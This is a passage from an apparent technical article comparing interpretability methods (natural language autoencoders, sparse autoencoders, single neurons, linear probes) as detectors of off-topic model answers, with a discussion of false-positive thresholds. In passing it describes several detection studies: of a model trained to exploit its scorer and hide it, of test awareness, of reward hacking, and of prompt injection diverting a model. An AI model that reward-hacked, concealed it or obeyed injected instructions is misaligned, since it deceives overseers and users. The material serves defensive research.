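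A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has no fixed dictionary, so it could describe a mismatch between question and answer even if no latent represents it. Anthropic hasn't published a test on off-topic text, but it has described a similar case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the data.

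In another test, an AI agent had to work out what was wrong with a model that had been trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data. An SAE trained on similar general text didn't reliably help. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

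This weakens the case for SAEs as the best tool for discovery, though the comparison wasn't entirely even. The NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already contained the hidden knowledge, while the SAE had to learn everything from activations. The results also depended on the layer. When NLAs were trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, their output mentioned some of the habits but never the scoring system.

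The descriptions often include false details, which is a serious flaw. A description of a text about Korean history might name a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more often true. The rate of false claims didn't fall during training.

False alarms also add up when a detector checks many tokens in each conversation. To find out whether Claude suspected it was being tested, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description suggested a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. If each description had just a 0.1% independent chance of a false alarm, this method would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations.

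Describing every token would also take a lot of compute, since a 300-token answer could need 150,000 tokens of description. For off-topic detection, an NLA makes more sense for investigating answers that a less compute-intensive detector has already flagged.

### The return to single neurons

Cammarata disputes the premise that motivated SAEs, which is that neurons are too confusing to interpret. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that roughly 90% have one main function and another 7% have two related functions.

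He attributes many of the odd combinations to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it mixed unrelated things. If most neurons are like this, there are no mixed features for an SAE to separate.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*) studied another Qwen model, which sends each token through a few of its many "expert" MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given an automatically written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

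Random text makes this test easy, for the same reason it does with latents. Tigges and colleagues also found that strong activations are easier to describe than weak ones, and an answer that has just begun to drift off topic may produce only weak activations.

The strongest reply so far is about scale. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about 20 times as many neurons. So a larger model may look sparser as a percentage even though a person would have many more neurons to interpret. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects some of Goodfire's work to carry over to closed models but points out that outsiders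 can't check this.

A neuron can also be easy to understand and still be a bad detector. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the word "John" more likely. It is active for both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Its output has one clear meaning, but anyone using it to detect religious text would get false alarms from text about computer security.

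Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by their descriptions and effects, without using labels, and tested them as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is much the same as how SAE latents perform.

Someone searching for an off-topic detector could therefore try neurons before training an SAE. Llama-3.3-70B has about 2.3 million neurons, so searching them needs a stricter correction for chance matches than searching 65,536 latents. The search should also cover strongly negative activations. Even if neurons are as clean as Cammarata thinks, an SAE on the residual stream has the advantage that a single latent can capture the combined output of hundreds of earlier neurons.

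### A baseline for off-topic answers

A probe is the first detector to try for a mismatch between prompt and answer, because the concept is already known and labeled examples are easy to produce. Shuffling answers between prompts produces any number of examples, and prefilled or steered answers add more realistic drift. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) is a good precedent. It describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is cheating to get a high score.

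One variant uses the change in the activation since the end of the prompt:

score = w · (x_now − x_prompt) + b

Subtracting one activation from another removes whatever they share, such as the general style of the conversation. Security researchers have used probes on these differences to detect when instructions hidden in a document divert a model from the user's task.

This works only if the model has already compared the answer with the prompt. Otherwise the score is the sum of one part that depends on the prompt and another that depends on the answer, and shuffling cancels both.

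One baseline is to embed the prompt and answer separately with an embedding model and calculate the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Cosine similarity multiplies the vectors together, so it can detect a mismatch without labels. It would miss an answer about hard-boiled eggs to a question about runny ones, because both are about eggs.

A second language model can read both texts and catch that error too. It takes more compute per answer, but its performance is the standard that detectors using less compute should approach. The shuffled examples still need the controls for an abrupt change of subject, since a trained probe will pick up that cue at least as readily as a latent search will.

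### Rare events and thresholds

Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is off-topic, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 answers, it flags 90 of the 100 off-topic ones and 999 of the 99,900 on-topic ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are right, or about 8%. In general,

precision = r t / (r t + (1 − r) f)

where r is the share of answers that are off-topic, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. For half of the alarms to be right, f would have to be about 0.09%.

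AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such low false positive rates. Suppose one detector scores half of the off-topic answers above every on-topic one and ranks the other half randomly among the on-topic answers. A second detector scores a quarter of the on-topic answers above every off-topic one and the remaining on-topic answers below them all. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the first catches about half of the off-topic answers and the second catches none.

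Kantamneni and colleagues compared methods by AUROC and never made the positive class rarer than 5%. A latent that is zero on nearly all normal text could still do better than a probe at very low false positive rates, even with a lower AUROC. But if the latent is also zero on a third of off-topic answers, no threshold will catch those answers without flagging every answer.

The threshold has to come from answers that played no part in training the detector or choosing the latent:

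1. Divide the *prompts* into three groups, so that no prompt appears in more than one. Train or search on the first group.
2. Score 10,000 real answers to prompts in the second group. Read those with the highest scores and remove any that are off-topic. There should be about ten, and leaving them in would push the threshold too high.
3. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, set the threshold at the tenth-highest remaining score.
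4. Measure both error rates on the third group, separately for each kind of off-topic answer.

Even with 10,000 answers, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.17%. With 1,000, the threshold would be the highest score, and the range would be about 0.003% to 0.37%.

A stricter threshold also misses more off-topic answers. If the detector above catches 60% of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it gives about 160 alarms per 100,000 answers, and 38% of those alarms are correct, compared with 8% at the looser threshold. Which threshold is better depends on how much a missed answer matters and how many alarms people have time to check.

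Another option is to keep the looser threshold and have a second language model read the 1,089 flagged answers. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, 81 true and 10 false alarms remain. The real result would probably be worse, because the second model may also misjudge answers that the first detector wrongly flags. If it confirmed 20% of the false alarms, only 29% of the final alarms would be correct.

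### Which detector to use

The choice depends mainly on whether the anomaly has a name and whether there are labelled examples of it.

| Situation | First choice | Where an SAE could help |
|---|---|---|
| Known anomaly, labelled examples | linear probe, using all tokens if the anomaly may be brief | finding false cues in the training data |
| Known anomaly, very few labels | logistic regression, plus more examples written by a language model | as one more candidate, if it wins on validation data |
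| Known anomaly, no labels | a second language model that reads the text | a latent whose label has passed tests on new text |
| Unknown anomaly, two models or sets of text to compare | contrastive search over latents or neurons | supplying the candidates |
| Unknown anomaly, only normal examples | distance from normal activations | showing which latents changed |
| An alarm that someone has to explain | the original text, then labelled latents or an NLA | suggesting a reason to test |

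The fifth row is based on the mixed results from "quirky" models. In the last row, a latent's label calls for the same caution as an NLA's description, because even dictionaries with partly random directions can get good labels.

Detecting off-topic answers should start with training a probe, then searching the autoencoder's latents for kinds of drift missing from the probe's training examples. A latent should replace the probe only if it catches more off-topic answers at the same false positive rate, on prompts not used to train or select either one.
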